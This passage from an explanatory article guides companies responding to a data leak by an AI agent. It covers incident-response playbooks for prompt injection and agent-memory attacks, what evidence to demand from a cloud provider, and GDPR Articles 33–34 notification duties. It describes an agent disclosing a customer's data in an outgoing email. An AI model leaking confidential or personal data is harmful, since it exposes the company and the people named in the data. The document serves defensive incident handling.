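The most detailed guidance is the *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. It includes separate playbooks for prompt injection and for attacks on an agent's memory. Each covers detection, containment and recovery in a standard format for automated procedures. The five playbooks listed in CoSAI's overview all deal with attacks, so a company would have to adapt them for a mistake like PixelLeak.

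The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, offers a shorter procedure that suits a small company better. Staff classify the incident, judge its severity and then contain it. The categories include data exposure, which covers a leak without an attacker. If data may still be leaving, the company should cut off its routes out before classifying anything. One of the centre's severity questions is whether the incident is ongoing, and it would be sensible to ask this first.

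Microsoft's advice is more general. The company argues that most of the usual principles still apply, such as containing the problem early and communicating openly, but that AI systems can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews the first one. The manufacturer therefore has reason to search for other leaks before treating the 9:12 email as an isolated event.

### What to ask the provider

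If the agent runs in a provider's cloud, the provider holds much of the evidence. The customer should immediately ask it to suspend automatic deletion, and then request:

- everything the company would log for an agent of its own, including outgoing requests and memory entries that someone has since deleted
- the safeguards that were on at the time, with any changes since
- the names of other companies that handled the data, and whether any of them has had a breach
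- whether the provider knows of a flaw that could explain the leak, and whether other customers have reported the same thing
- a written statement of what the provider can't determine

Companies should put these requests into the contract, because a provider may otherwise refuse or may already have deleted the data. The agent's reasoning would also help, though providers often withhold it. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood researchers the raw reasoning in its transcripts, but its agreement with them excluded questions about how well its safeguards worked and how far the break-in went. Customers should also check which questions a provider's report leaves out.

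### When EU law requires notification

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if the leaked data concerns identifiable people. A price list alone doesn't count as personal data, but an order sheet with the name and email address of a supplier's sales contact does. The law covers accidental as well as unlawful disclosure, so the duty to notify doesn't depend on whether an attacker, an agent's mistake or an employee caused the leak.

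Under Article 33, the company that decides how and why to use the data must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 also requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high. Leaking a sales contact's work address would rarely create a high risk, but leaking an employee's medical details might well. There are some exceptions to this requirement, for example if encryption makes the data unreadable to the recipient. The company must document every personal data breach, including those it doesn't report.

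An AI provider that processes the data on the company's behalf must inform the company without undue delay once it learns of a breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. An alarm alone may not provide that certainty, so the company has a short time to investigate. The manufacturer would be reasonably certain as soon as someone opened the attachment in the mail server's copy of the 9:12 email and saw the contact's name.

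A silent leak is harder to assess because the company may know what the agent read but not what data left, so it has to judge the risk from what the agent could have disclosed. The GDPR allows companies to provide information in stages, so the company shouldn't wait for a complete log before sending the first notice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring companies to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Companies should check whether these changes are in force before relying on them.
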